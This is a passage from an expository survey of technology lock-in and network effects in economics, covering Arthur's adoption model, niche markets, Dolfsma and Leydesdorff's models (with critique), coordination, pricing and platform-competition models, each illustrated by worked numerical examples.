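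This argument holds only if members of the niche care mainly about compatibility with one another. If they also need compatibility with the outside world, the newcomer has to compete with the incumbent's whole network, however small the niche is. Bus fleets are fairly close to the first case, because buses that share a depot need the same fuel, spare parts and mechanics, whatever other cities use. Buses are also a small part of the vehicle market, about 0.2% of Germany's motor vehicles in 2006, according to Aigle and colleagues.

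The main example of a niche is SunLine Transit of Thousand Palms, California. In 1992 it decided to replace its entire diesel fleet with compressed natural gas buses, when only 25 full-size buses of that kind were operating in the United States. The buses arrived in 1994, and by 2000 the United States had 3,500 natural gas buses. Chattanooga, Tennessee, was an even narrower niche. Its transport authority ran battery buses on a free shuttle through a flat city centre 3.2 kilometres long, changed the batteries at a depot at midday, and paid for the service out of parking fees. Grants of nearly $20 million covered the car parks and the first buses.

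These cases are better evidence for protected niches than for the takeover formula. SunLine's management converted its whole fleet, so the new technology started with every user and chance played no part. Chattanooga's buses survived with large subsidies on a route chosen to suit them. Aigle and colleagues call theirs a toy model for organizing observations, and acknowledge that some of its three parameters may not be measurable in practice. Their account of SunLine's influence is plausible, since Los Angeles later adopted natural gas buses too, but it does not separate the effect of the company's example from that of emission rules.

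### Growth from outside the installed base

In a growing market, a challenger can recruit people who use neither technology, while in a fixed population it must win over the incumbent's users. Growth doesn't necessarily help the challenger, though. In Arthur's model every adopter is a newcomer, and after lock-in they all join the leader, so faster growth widens the lead sooner and gives a rival's supporters less time. If A leads by 1,770 in the worked example, B needs about 1,830 adopters in a row for the market to lock in to B. That would take eighteen years at 100 arrivals a year and less than two at 1,000 a year, but each year of delay in the faster market adds 1,000 to A's lead.

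Growth helps a challenger when newcomers care little about the existing users, as they may in a new country or with a new use for the product. Suppose the old market has stopped growing with A ahead by 1,770 users, and a new group of buyers gives each old user a small fraction w of the weight it gives to its own members. A then starts with an effective lead of 1,770·w in the new group, and the formula for the odds of lock-in gives B's chance of winning that group.

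| Weight on each old user | A's effective head start | B's chance of winning the new group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 18 | 35% |
| 2% | 35 | 20% |
| 3.4% or more | 60 or more | 0 |

Even a very weak tie is enough to spread lock-in from the old group to the new one. The separation that gives B a chance in the new group also keeps it from spreading back to the old one. If old and new buyers give each other's users a weight of 1%, B must lead by about 171,000 users in the new group before S-types in the old market choose it again. If the two groups later value each other's users fully, a lead of about 1,830 is enough to win over both types. The challenger's best prospect is therefore a group that stays separate while it grows and then joins the main market.

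In Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's account, the DVD first gained share for reasons such as its capacity for storing data, and the home video market tipped from VHS to DVD once that share was large enough. A buyer who wanted a disc for computer files had no reason to care how many households owned VHS recorders. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff give no sales figures, so it is unclear how much of the DVD's early growth came from such buyers and how much from people who wanted a better picture.

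Firms also compete for new customers. In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that switching costs can encourage small-scale entry, but they discourage attempts to take a rival's existing customers. An incumbent with many captive customers may keep its price high for them rather than cut it for everyone to win new ones. But the threat of entry can also lead an incumbent to charge little, as Fudenberg and Tirole show in *Pricing a Network Good to Deter Entry*. They also show that an installed base can keep out an incompatible rival much as spare factory capacity can. They note that both sides in the American antitrust case against Microsoft seemed to agree that its price for Windows did not maximise short-run monopoly profit.

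New buyers may choose a challenger over the established product. Katz and Shapiro (1992) set out conditions under which a market with network effects moves too readily to a new, incompatible technology, contrary to the usual presumption that it stays too long with the old one. Market growth gives a challenger an opportunity, but which product gains from that growth depends on prices and on what buyers expect others to do.

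The next table lists the effects of size by mechanism.

| What is larger | Effect on lock-in | Effect on escape | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adopters over time | More likely, because the lead has longer to reach a barrier | Harder, because the leader's lead keeps growing | Buyers respond to the number of users, and the supply of adopters continues |
| Present market, compared with the lead | Less likely from now on, if the market is still open | A reversal may stop at balance | Buyers ignore small differences in share or small gains |
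| Fixed population of users | Luck matters less and the starting numbers matter more | Much harder for a newcomer with few users; easier for one already past its critical mass | Users replace equipment one at a time and value each other's choices |
| Inflow of new buyers | Stronger if they value the installed base | Easier if they form a separate group that later joins the main market | New countries, new uses or new generations of buyers |

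## A third selection pressure as a way out

The escapes described so far all depend on someone intervening from outside to improve the rival, weaken a network effect or open up a new group of buyers. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff wanted a model in which the system's own workings could also undo a lock-in. They started from the idea in evolutionary economics that inventors and firms produce variety, which a "selection environment" then narrows. The market is one such environment, because buyers take up some products and ignore others. Technology is another, because engineers build on designs that already work.

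Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that Arthur's model implicitly contains two selection environments, the market and technology, and that lock-in occurs when the two change together. Politics or corporate strategy can act as a third. The lock-in survives if the third environment is stable and compatible with the other two, but a shift in it can disrupt them. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff treat the three as equals, so any two can lock together. Leydesdorff earlier gave the example of the Soviet economies, where governments and large-scale technologies became tied to each other while market forces were weak.

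### From one selection to three

Their first step is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it crowds itself:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

Here x lies between 0 and 1, and a is the growth rate. With a = 2 and a start at 0.1, x goes to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42 and settles at 0.5. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff read a·x as the variation that technological development produces, which they call v, and (1 − x) as the market's selection. With a second selection the expression becomes

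f(x) = v(1 − x)².

This curve has a single lowest point, at x = 1. They take that point to be where the system rests, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. Over time, the valley forms the path along which technology and market hold each other in place.

Adding a third selection identical to the other two gives f(x) = v(1 − x)³, a curve that flattens out at x = 1 but has no valley. If the three selections differ in strength, the curve has a valley and a hilltop. For instance, if the three factors reach zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the valley is at x = 0.33 and the hilltop at x = 0.67. The system returns to the valley after a small push, but a push past the hilltop sends it towards a different lock-in.

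The algebra gives this picture little support. In the logistic equation, f(x) is the next value of x, so the system rests where f(x) = x, and the lowest point of the curve has no special meaning. When a = 2, the system rests at the curve's highest point. The term v is also not a constant, because Dolfsma and Leydesdorff defined it as a·x. Substituting this into the two-selection expression gives a·x(1 − x)², which has a maximum at x = 1/3 and a minimum at x = 1, so the tipping point does not need a third selection.

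They also emphasize the minus sign that appears when the cubic is multiplied out, and argue that two selections could not produce it. The sign comes from having an odd number of (1 − x) factors, and a fourth selection would reverse it. For x between 0 and 1, f(x) is positive however many selections there are.

### Two coupled compartments

The second step borrows from *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, in which Alan Turing (1952) showed how chemicals that react and spread through an embryo could turn uniform tissue into a pattern. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff use a pair of equations in this style to describe how a tight coupling dissolves:

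dx1/dt = −a·x1 + D(x1 − x2) + S

dx2/dt = −a·x2 + D(x2 − x1) + S

Each of two compartments produces the same substance at rate S, loses a fraction a of it per unit of time and exchanges it with the other compartment at rate D. (This a is a rate of decay and has nothing to do with the growth rate above.) Nothing changes when both hold S/a. To find out whether that even state lasts, subtract the second equation from the first. The gap between the compartments, g = x1 − x2, then follows

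dg/dt = (2D − a)·g,

so a gap shrinks if D is less than a/2 and grows if D is more.

Suppose a and S are both 1, so that each compartment rests at 1, and an accident leaves them at 1.05 and 0.95. With D = 0.4, the gap halves every 3.5 units of time. With D = 0.6, it doubles every 3.5 units, and the second compartment is empty after about 15. The equations would then push x2 below zero, so the model needs an extra rule to keep it at zero. Everything the second compartment makes then flows into the first, which ends up holding 2.

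All of this depends on the sign of the exchange term. D(x1 − x2) is positive when the first compartment holds more, so the substance flows from the poorer compartment to the richer one. Ordinary diffusion runs from higher to lower concentration, as Turing specified for each of his substances. With the sign reversed, the gap follows dg/dt = −(a + 2D)·g, the even state is stable for any D, and faster diffusion restores it sooner. The sign in the 2009 paper is not a misprint, since the same equations appear in Leydesdorff's *Reaction-diffusion dynamics* (2006), which credits them to the biologist Robert Rosen, and the condition D > a/2 follows only from the sign as printed.

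Turing did produce instability from ordinary diffusion. Petitot (2015), in *Complexity and self-organization in Turing*, calls this somewhat paradoxical, since two stabilising processes combine to destabilise. But Turing's mechanism needs two substances, and the equations for lock-in have no counterpart to the second. In his two-cell example, the first substance promotes the production of both and the second inhibits it. Without exchange between the cells, the state with equal amounts in each is stable. The second substance diffuses nine times as fast as the first, so a cell that happens to have slightly more of both loses its inhibitor faster than its promoter, and its small advantage grows. If both diffused at the same rate, the advantage would die away. Venkatachalam and Kumar (2021), in *Economic Structures and Dynamics*, state the general condition for economists, that the inhibitor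 must spread faster than the activator.

The equations make more sense if the exchange term represents the pull of the larger network on users of the smaller one, rather than diffusion. Let x1 and x2 be the users of technologies A and B, S the newcomers each attracts per year, a the fraction of users who drop out each year, and D the strength of that pull. The even split then becomes unstable when D exceeds a/2. This is a compact description of increasing returns, much like the earlier model of market shares, where an even split became unstable once network effects were strong enough relative to the spread of tastes. On this reading, though, raising D strengthens the winner's lead, and the market returns to balance only if D falls below a/2.

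Dolfsma and Leydesdorff conclude the opposite, that a rising D breaks a lock-in, and claim that one mechanism "explains both lock-in and break-out". It can explain both only because the compartments change meaning. In the explanation of lock-in, they are two competing technologies, and the lock-in is the uneven state. In the explanation of breakout, they are a technology and its market, and the lock-in is the even state, which the instability destroys. *While a Storm is Raging on the Open Sea* (2009), another account of the same ideas, is easier to defend on this point because it treats lock-in, which fuses two systems, and bifurcation, which separates them, as "analytically independent" mechanisms.

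The equations have only two variables and leave out the third selection, which enters only in the surrounding text, as a possible source of the first small deviation. They also leave out adopters and all the payoffs in Arthur's table, so D cannot be calculated from what buyers gain by choosing A or B. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff do not explain how to measure D. They attribute the DVD's victory over VHS to a change in D but estimate neither D nor a, so the case cannot test the threshold. Their policy advice rests on Arthur's barrier formula instead.

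### How a market's own growth could undo a lock-in

A winning technology keeps spreading until it reaches conditions unlike those in which it won. Leydesdorff's example is a small producer whose manufacturing and marketing have grown up together. A multinational buys the firm, worldwide sales begin to drive its decisions, and it may move production elsewhere, so the success of the local arrangement leads to its end. *Triple Helix Indicators of Knowledge-Based Innovation Systems* (2009) uses the same example and adds that a region such as Silicon Valley may be complex enough to sustain itself through further innovation. However, the example concerns a firm's ties to a place and doesn't include a rival technology.

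In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, growth after lock-in only adds to the leader's lead. For growth to weaken the lock-in instead, the value of each existing user to newcomers must fall faster than the number of users rises. If the lead doubles, the value per user must fall by more than half before people who naturally prefer B would lose less by returning to it.

Crowding could have this effect. Suppose a network of m users is worth 0.01m − 0.000001m² to a newcomer, so its value rises up to 5,000 users and then falls, as a wireless network's might. Natural preferences are worth 0.6, as before. If A locks in while B is stuck at 1,500 users, A's advantage first grows and then shrinks. When A reaches about 8,400 users, people with a natural preference for B start choosing it again, and about 170 adopters later everyone chooses B. B grows until the two networks are almost equal,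 even though nobody improved it or intervened on its behalf. The market then stays shared because whichever technology gets ahead becomes the more crowded one.

This is the breakout from within that Dolfsma and Leydesdorff were looking for, and it needs only one selection process, buyers' choices. It works only if crowding makes the technology worse. A file format does not get worse when millions of people use it, so its lock-in would not wear out in this way.

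### University, industry and government

Leydesdorff had already tried to add a third process to Arthur's simulation in work on the "triple helix", his and Henry Etzkowitz's name for the intertwined relations of universities, industry and government. He first had each adopter choose between markets C and D as well as between technologies A and B, with a separate random preference for each pair. When the two choices did not affect each other, the simulation locked in on one choice and later on the other. With three separate choices there were eight possible combinations, and three lock-ins followed one after another.

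Leydesdorff's remark that lock-in becomes more likely as choices are added is true of the first lock-in but not of the last. With the parameters of the worked example, a single choice has a 77% chance of locking in within 5,000 adopters. With three independent choices, the chance that at least one has locked in by then is 99%, but the chance that all three have is only 46%.

He then coupled two choices, which made lock-in much stronger. In one version, the network effects rose by a thousandth whenever a particular pair of preferences arrived. If every pair has this effect, as he suggested, each network effect rises with half of all arrivals. After 2,000 adopters, each is 2.7 times as strong, and the switching barrier has dropped from a lead of 60 to a lead of 22. After 10,000, each is about 150 times as strong. Almost any market would then lock in quickly, whether or not the technology suited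 its market segment.

Runs of 30,000 adopters with three coupled choices gave more varied results. In one run, a trailing combination overtook the leader, which kept a considerable share. In another the early leader lost outright, and in others two combinations coexisted. Leydesdorff inferred that when three processes interact, a policy will often miss its target, even though the system needs such disturbances to develop. This is in tension with the later proposal, because a government that wants a particular result has little use for a third process that can break a lock-in unpredictably.

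The coupling may also be flawed. E and F here stand for the third pair of options. The original program counted an adopter towards the combination A, C, E if A was worth more than B, C more than D, and E more than F. Leydesdorff changed the middle condition to C being worth more than E. His description implies that the other seven counting rules stayed the same. If so, an adopter who chose A, D and E could count towards two combinations, while another adopter counted towards none. These counts affect later adopters' payoffs, so some of the surprising runs may result from faulty counting. The three processes are also identical in the program, so nothing in it distinguishes a government from a university or a firm.

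*Rotational Symmetry and the Transformation of Innovation Systems in a Triple Helix* (2012) also claims that three is the critical number. It argues from the symmetries of the interactions that two-way interactions tend towards equilibrium or lock-in, while three-way ones can break an existing trajectory. A smooth system that changes continuously under fixed rules does need at least three variables to be chaotic, but the logistic equation, which moves in steps, becomes chaotic with a single variable once its growth rate passes about 3.57, as Dolfsma and Leydesdorff themselves note. A technology can also escape lock-in without chaos.

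### Reversal without a third selection

Cantner and Vannuccini obtain a reversal by combining two processes. The first is their replicator model, described earlier, in which technologies of above-average quality gain market share. The second is quality improvement, for which they consider three rules. If every technology improves at the same rate γ, the best one takes the whole market. If a technology with share x improves at the rate γx, the leader pulls away faster, and a technology that starts out slightly worse but much more widely used can overtake its rival in quality before losing its customers. This second rule brings the model closest to Arthur's kind of lock-in.

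Under the third rule, a technology with market share x improves at the rate γ(1 − x), so a larger share slows its improvement. Let γ be 5% a year and let A have 80% of the market. A then improves by 1% a year and B by 4%. If A starts out 20% better, B catches up within about six years. In practice it catches up sooner, because A gains share while it is the better product and so improves even more slowly. A still has most of the buyers at that point, so B keeps improving faster, passes A and starts to take its customers. Once B has more than half the market, A improves faster again. This is why the technologies in the simulations kept overtaking one another.

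A movement towards monopoly can therefore reverse without political intervention, but the dominance that reverses is mostly based on merit, which is not lock-in as defined at the start. Cantner and Vannuccini acknowledge that empirical tests of this kind of selection have given ambiguous results at best.

They also question whether lock-in is a well-defined concept, because economists use the word in conflicting ways. Arthur and David treated it as an outcome of path dependence, while the social scientist Scott Page lists it among the causes. Page also distinguishes processes in which the order of past events matters from "phat" dependent ones, in which only the totals matter. The two are easy to confuse in Arthur's model. An adopter needs to know only how many people have chosen each technology, not the order in which they chose. But the order in which adopters arrive still matters, because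 an early run of people who prefer A can lock the market in to it.

Cantner and Vannuccini blame the weakness less on the concept than on how economists understand history-dependent processes. Part of their case against permanent lock-in is that new options keep entering real markets. They cite an urn model by Luigi Marengo and Paolo Zeppini in which drawing one special ball adds a new colour, so new competitors keep appearing as long as the process runs. Arthur's result that one technology eventually excludes the other applies to a market with only two options, A and B, so it can't be used to estimate how long the winner will last once somebody invents C.

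## When adopters look ahead and firms compete for them

In Arthur's model, adopters look only at how many people have already chosen each technology, and nobody sets the prices they pay. Real buyers also guess what others will choose next, and many technologies have an owner who can cut the price to attract customers. These two differences can end lock-in that would persist in Arthur's model, but they can also lock in a technology that has no lead.

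### A hundred users and a better alternative

Suppose that 100 people use an old technology when a new one appears. The old one is worth 2 + 0.05n to each of its users and the new one 4 + 0.05n, where n is the number of people using that technology. Unlike Arthur's adopters, these people can switch at any time and at no cost. Each gets 7 from the old technology. Anyone who switched alone would get 4.05, so nobody wants to, although each would get 9 if all 100 switched together.

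When m people have moved, the new technology gives 4 + 0.05m and the old one gives 7 − 0.05m. Both give 5.5 at m = 30, so 30 is the new technology's critical mass. If fewer people than that have moved, they want to go back, and if more have, the rest want to follow.

In general, if N people use the old technology, the new one is better by q, and each user adds b to a technology's value, the critical mass is (N − q/b)/2. In the example, each extra unit of quality lowers the critical mass by ten users, and it reaches zero when the new technology is better by 5. Farrell and Klemperer cite a rule of thumb from Andrew Grove, then head of the chip maker Intel, that an incompatible improvement has to be "ten times better".

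Both outcomes in the example, everyone staying and everyone moving, are stable because each person does what they expect everyone else to do. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, added such expectations to the theory of competition between a few firms. In their fulfilled-expectations equilibrium, buyers correctly forecast the size of each network. When the firms' products are incompatible, some equilibria divide the market evenly and others concentrate it, even though the firms are identical.

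### Starting a bandwagon

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner argued in 1985 that the bad outcome disappears if users choose in turn and know one another's preferences. Suppose each of the 100 users decides once, after seeing all earlier decisions. The last user moves if at least 30 others have moved. The second-to-last user can work that out, and so can each user before them, back to the first, who moves because the other 99 will follow. Even if the first 39 users refuse, the fortieth can still start the bandwagon, because the remaining 61 users would each get 7.05 from the new technology.

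The reasoning is fragile when there are many users. Farrell and Klemperer point out that the first user has to trust a chain of about as many steps as there are people, and the result fails if that trust is misplaced. In the example, a first user whom nobody follows falls from 7 to 4.05. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people find coordination hard.

Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model also covers users who do not know one another's preferences. In a small example with the same structure, two firms share an old standard. It is worth 1 to each firm while both use it, because they are compatible, and 0 to a firm left alone on it. A new standard is worth 1 + θ to a firm if both adopt it and θ if only that firm does. Each firm knows its own θ but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. A firm can switch on either of two dates.

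A firm with θ above −1 will follow a leader, since following is better than being left behind. A leader therefore has a three in four chance of being followed. A firm that leads expects a payoff of θ + 0.75, while one that waits keeps the old standard unless the other firm leads. A firm therefore leads only if its θ exceeds about 0.41.

If θ is 0.3 for both firms, both would gain from a joint switch, but neither starts one. This is excess inertia, where users stay with a technology although they would collectively be better off leaving it. If θ is 0.5 for one firm and −0.9 for the other, the first switches and the second follows reluctantly. This is excess momentum, because the switch leaves them worse off by a combined 0.4. Talking to each other does not necessarily help, because the reluctant firm can gain by pretending it would never follow.

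### New users and those left behind

In many markets, existing users keep the technology they have and newcomers decide which technology grows. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that such markets can adopt a new technology too slowly or too readily. The earliest adopters bear most of the temporary losses from incompatibility, which causes inertia. They also ignore the harm to the installed base, which causes momentum.

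To see the inertia, suppose that the benefit of a network stops growing at 100 users, so the old technology stays at 7 and the new one can reach 9. Ten newcomers arrive each year, and all of them choose the new technology. The first does worse than on the old one for six years, until the new network has 60 users. Even if he expected to use the new technology forever, he would refuse it if he discounted the future at more than about 11% a year. The next newcomer would face the same choice, so nobody would adopt it, although each later user could gain up to 2 a year. If 20 people arrived each year, the first would adopt it at discount rates of up to about 23%, so faster growth makes the switch easier.

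Momentum appears if benefits keep growing with the network and the new technology is better by 6 instead of 2. A newcomer then gets 8.05 from the new technology and 7.05 from the old one, a gain of 1. But each of the 100 existing users would have gained 0.05 if the newcomer had joined them, a total of 5. Newcomers who compare the two networks will choose the new technology if its advantage is more than 5, but their choice benefits users as a whole only if the advantage is more than 10.

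The owner of the old technology could respond by offering newcomers a discount, starting at slightly over 1. Each newcomer who accepts reduces the new technology's advantage by 0.05, so the discount can shrink by the same amount. After 20 newcomers the advantage is gone and the owner can end the discount, which has cost about 10.5 in total. Farrell and Saloner conclude that such temporary price cutting "can permanently prevent entry". Announcing a new product before it is ready can have the opposite effect if it persuades newcomers to wait, because the old technology's user base then stops growing.

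### Why users wait

Existing users who can leave may still prefer others to go first. Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2022), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, model people who get chances to migrate at random times, perhaps when a friend mentions the new platform, and who can accept or wait for another chance. Biglaiser and colleagues assume the expectations most favourable to migration, so any failure to migrate comes from the incentive to wait.

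Their surprising result is that more chances to migrate strengthen the incumbent. The 100-user example shows why. Suppose that each user first hears of the new technology at a rate of μ a year, that everyone accepts, and that a user who refuses hears again at a rate of λ a year. The new technology is worse by 3 at the start and better by 7 once everyone else has moved. If users discount the future at rate r, the earliest will accept only if

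7μ ≥ 3(r + λ).

With a discount rate of 5% and no second chance to switch, μ has to be only about 0.02, because a user who refuses will end up alone on the old technology. If refusers get another chance about once a year, μ has to be at least 0.45. If they get one every month, μ has to be above 5, which means that users typically hear of the newcomer within weeks. The threshold rises because users who can switch whenever they like have little reason to switch early.

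Biglaiser and colleagues also find that the incumbent's advantage shrinks, but does not disappear, if people can use both platforms at once. An entrant can reduce that advantage further by committing to cap its number of users, because people who wait to join may then find no place left.

They contrast Google+, which Google launched against Facebook in 2011 and closed in 2019, with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, the European Commission approved the purchase partly because it thought developers were able and willing to switch. On this model, being able to leave easily isn't enough to protect developers, because it also makes it easy to wait. Being able to keep a project on two sites at once would protect them better.

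### Firms that own a technology

A firm that owns a technology can profit from later adopters, so it has reason to pay early ones to join. Selling cheaply at first, often below cost, is called penetration pricing. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed it in 1986 in a market with two generations of buyers. Farrell and Klemperer describe such models as having network effects strong enough that later buyers follow earlier ones if both products sell at cost.

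Suppose A costs 4 to make in the first period and 6 in the second, while B costs 5 and then 3. If anyone can make either product, competition drives prices down to cost. Early buyers choose A and later buyers follow, so making one unit in each period costs 10 in total, instead of 8 with B. If instead each product has an owner and later buyers will pay up to 10, A's owner will cut its price to as little as 4 − (10 − 6) = 0 to win the early buyers, and B's owner will go as low as 5 − (10 − 3) = −2. B wins because its lower future cost lets its owner offer early buyers a lower price.

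This works if the loser of the first period leaves the market. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the loser stays and limits what the winner can charge later, so the gain from winning depends on both the winner's own second-period efficiency and its rival's inefficiency. Second-period costs therefore count twice. In the table, the other market has the same B but a cheaper A.

| Costs in the two periods | Cheaper overall | Winner if nobody owns them | Winner if both have owners and the loser leaves | Winner if both have owners and the loser stays |
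|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 and 6; B: 5 and 3 | B | A | B | B |
| A: 2 and 5; B: 5 and 3 | A | A | A | B |

Ownership can therefore correct a bias towards early adopters or create one towards later adopters. If only one technology has an owner, it gains an advantage unrelated to its merits, because nobody will sell the other below cost. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that early prices usually reflect future efficiency in full. Firms cannot forecast later profits well and cannot always borrow against them, and a price below zero attracts people who take the product without using it.

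How much a firm can charge also depends on how buyers form expectations. In the 100-user example, suppose each technology has an owner, production costs nothing, and the losing owner is willing to charge zero.

| Buyers expect everyone to choose | Winner | Highest price the winner can charge | What each user is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better deal at current prices | New | 2 | 7 |
| The technology of higher quality, whatever the prices | New | 6.95 | 2.05 |
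| The technology that won before | Old | 2.95 | 4.05 |

Owners compete away the value of the network only when buyers look for the better deal. If buyers expect the better technology to win regardless of price, it does win, but its owner takes nearly all the benefit. Users would have been better off if they had all used the old technology at a price of zero. If buyers expect the past winner to win again, the old technology's owner earns 2.95 from each user even though its product is inferior.

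In theory, the new technology's owner could overcome this last expectation with a price that depends on how many people buy. The owner might promise each user a benefit, net of the price, of slightly more than 7, whatever the others do. Someone who joined alone would have to be paid about 2.95, but if all 100 joined, each could pay nearly 2 and still be better off than before. Everyone should therefore accept, and the owner never has to pay the subsidy. Such contracts are rare. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that buyers doubt whether a new firm could pay the subsidies, and that owners again risk attracting people who sign up without using the product.

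### Adding switching costs

The discussion so far has assumed that users lose nothing by changing technology. A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to learn a new program. It links one customer's purchases over time, whereas a network effect links the choices of different people. Firms typically respond to switching costs by charging low prices at first and raising them once customers are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs probably raise prices on balance.

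Switching costs also slow movement in both directions, so they can protect a small firm from losing customers to a large one. *Bertrand Competition in Markets with Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Suleymanova and Wey, 2008) models two firms with otherwise identical products that begin with given market shares and then set prices. Some customers can switch for almost nothing, while others find it expensive. Let t be the switching cost for the most reluctant customer when one firm has the whole market, and b the value of a network that everyone uses. The outcome depends on the starting shares and on the ratio k = t/b.

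In an equilibrium where both firms sell, each charges a price proportional to its share, so the larger firm charges more. In this equilibrium, a firm's distance from a 50% share is multiplied each period by k/(3k − 2). The next table applies this to a firm that starts with 60%.

| Ratio of switching costs to network effects, k | Share after one period | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | Shares converge on 50% |
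| 0.9 | 63% | The leader grows until it has the whole market |
| 0.7 | 100% | The rival has no customers left |
| 0.4 | 45%, or all or nothing | Expectations decide between sharing and monopoly |

When switching costs are high, the leader loses some customers by charging a higher price, and the firms end up sharing the market. A leader is certain to take the whole market in a single period only when switching costs are intermediate. For a leader starting with a 60% share, this means a switching cost k between about 0.63 and 0.71. When switching costs are very low, customers can leave the leader as easily as join it, so either firm may win.

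Suleymanova and Wey find that switching costs can preserve competition that network effects would destroy, but that monopoly is almost inevitable if either switching costs or network effects strengthen over time. The buyers and firms in their model look only one period ahead. A leading firm that looked further ahead might keep its price down instead of losing share.

### Can a better entrant unseat the expected winner?

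*Dynamic competition with network externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2020) models platform owners who plan ahead. Two platforms compete for identical users in every period, and one wins them all. Users have no switching costs, but they expect the last winner to win again, and they join it whenever that is each user's best choice if everyone else joins too. The platform that users expect to win is called focal.

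The 100-user example fits their model. The full network is worth 5 to each user, and the new platform is better by 2. While the old platform is focal, it can charge 3 more than the new one and still keep everyone. If the new platform were focal, it could charge 7 more than the old one. The old platform wins if the two compete only once.

With two periods, being focal in the second is worth 7 per user to the new platform's owner and 3 to the old platform's owner. Let δ be the weight that owners put on the next period's profit. To win the first period, the new platform's owner will price up to 7δ below cost, and the old platform's owner up to 3δ. The difference, 4δ, has to exceed the old platform's head start of 3, so δ must be above 0.75. With three periods, a δ of about 0.41 is enough, and as periods are added the minimum δ falls towards 0.3. Patience therefore helps the better platform,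 because its owner has more to gain from its becoming focal.

That changes if the contest has no end. The better platform still wins for certain if δ is between 0.3 and 0.7, but above 0.7 either platform can hold the market indefinitely. The old, worse platform can keep its users if its owner would always fight to regain them. The owner would have to price 7 below cost once but would then earn 3 in every later period, which is profitable if δ is above 0.7. The new platform's owner knows that any victory would last only one period, so it never prices below cost.

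At an interest rate of 10%, δ is about 0.91 if users reconsider every year, and either the better or the worse platform can win. If they reconsider only every seven years, δ is about 0.51, and the better platform wins. A worse technology can therefore realistically persist because of its history when people can drop the product at short notice.

Halaburda and colleagues also modeled buyers who faced switching costs but no network effects. In that case the best platform always won when firms were patient, so a better platform's failure to win under network effects comes from users' beliefs about one another. They also let quality change at random from period to period. The platform with the higher average quality then tends to win even when its current version is worse. This tendency is stronger when firms are more patient, so users may be worse off with more patient firms.

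Halaburda and Yehezkel (2019), in *Focality Advantage in Platform Competition*, introduced partial focality, in which users' expectations favour a platform only to some degree, and found that looking ahead can either help or hurt the better platform. Ma (2026), in *Focality Dynamics and Platform Competition*, asks how quickly those expectations respond to wins and losses. In the model, a platform's focality moves part of the way towards 100% after each period if it won, or towards zero if it lost. The persistence ρ is the fraction of the old expectation that carries over.

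In the 100-user example, the old platform wins a single contest if its focality is at least 70%. With two periods and a δ of 0.9, Ma's formula gives a threshold of about 79% when ρ is 0.5, but only 71% when ρ is 0.9. An inferior incumbent therefore survives more easily when users revise their expectations more slowly. Ma finds the same in an endless contest, where users also pay more because the better platform has less reason to subsidise them when one win changes their expectations so little.

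Persistence can also differ between the platforms, for instance because one has a stronger brand. If the old platform keeps 0.9 of its focality after a loss and the new one keeps only 0.5, patience helps the old platform unless the new one is better by more than 3.3. If they keep 0.8 and 0.6, the limit falls to about 1.7, and patience helps the new platform. Ma also lets the platforms advertise to shift expectations and finds that the better platform always has the stronger incentive to advertise.

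These models assume that users are identical, that a loser can stay in the market for ever at no cost, and that owners can work out the whole future of the contest. Lee, Lee and Lee object in *Exploration and Exploitation in the Presence of Network Externalities* that if firms could see that far ahead, Intel would not have agonised in the early 1990s over whether to adopt RISC, a faster but incompatible chip design. Intel kept the old design and prospered in personal computers, while RISC replaced it in workstations.

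Their explanation is that workstations had many "power users", who could rewrite their own software and so cared little about compatibility. In their simulations, an incompatible technology did better when power users were common, or when it arrived before the old one had taken off. In the 100-user example, thirty people who didn't care how many others used a technology would switch at once, since the new one is worth 4 to them and the old one 2. Thirty is exactly the critical mass, so the other seventy would follow.

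### Which of Arthur's conclusions survive

Markets with strong network effects still tend towards a single winner, but firms' pricing can prevent it. Arthur and Andrzej Ruszczynski modelled this in 1992. They found that a large firm charged high prices and lost share when firms discounted the future heavily, but kept its prices low and strengthened its lead when firms were patient.

Early adopters also usually keep more influence over the outcome than later ones. Price cuts by the technologies' owners can offset this advantage, or even reverse it when the loser stays in the market, but Farrell and Klemperer judge that a bias towards early preferences remains more likely than a bias towards later ones.

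In Arthur's model, nobody can predict the winner because it depends on the order in which adopters arrive. Halaburda and colleagues' model with fixed qualities has no chance events, and when firms are moderately patient, an observer could predict the winner. When firms are very patient, even complete knowledge of payoffs and prices isn't enough to predict the winner, because there are two possible winners and the outcome depends on which one the firms and users expect to win.

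Inflexibility changes most when adopters look ahead. In Arthur's model, each new user of the leading technology after lock-in raises the improvement a rival needs to displace it. If existing users can move together, the size of the installed base no longer matters, and any improvement is worth the switch. A small subsidy or other small change in payoffs still does not cause a switch, as in Arthur's model, because a user who moves alone loses 2.95 in the example. But a change in expectations can make all users switch at once.

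An inferior technology can still win, but competition between owners limits how inferior it can be. In the 100-user example, a new technology that was better by more than 5 would win whatever users expected. If its advantage were smaller, its owner could still profit from organising the switch. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that bad lock-ins last mainly for this reason. Their argument is strong where a firm owns the better technology and can afford early losses, but weak for a keyboard layout or a spelling system, which anyone may use, so nobody can recover the cost of persuading people to change.

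## Critical mass, converters and temporary taxes as ways to force a switch

Where nobody can profit from organising a switch, a government, a standards body or a large group of users has to do it. In the 100-user example, all would gain by switching together, but a user who switches alone loses 2.95. A policy can more than offset that loss, so that users gain even by switching alone. Or it can get 30 users, the new technology's critical mass, to switch by some other means, and the rest will then follow.

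### Quality, compatibility and critical mass

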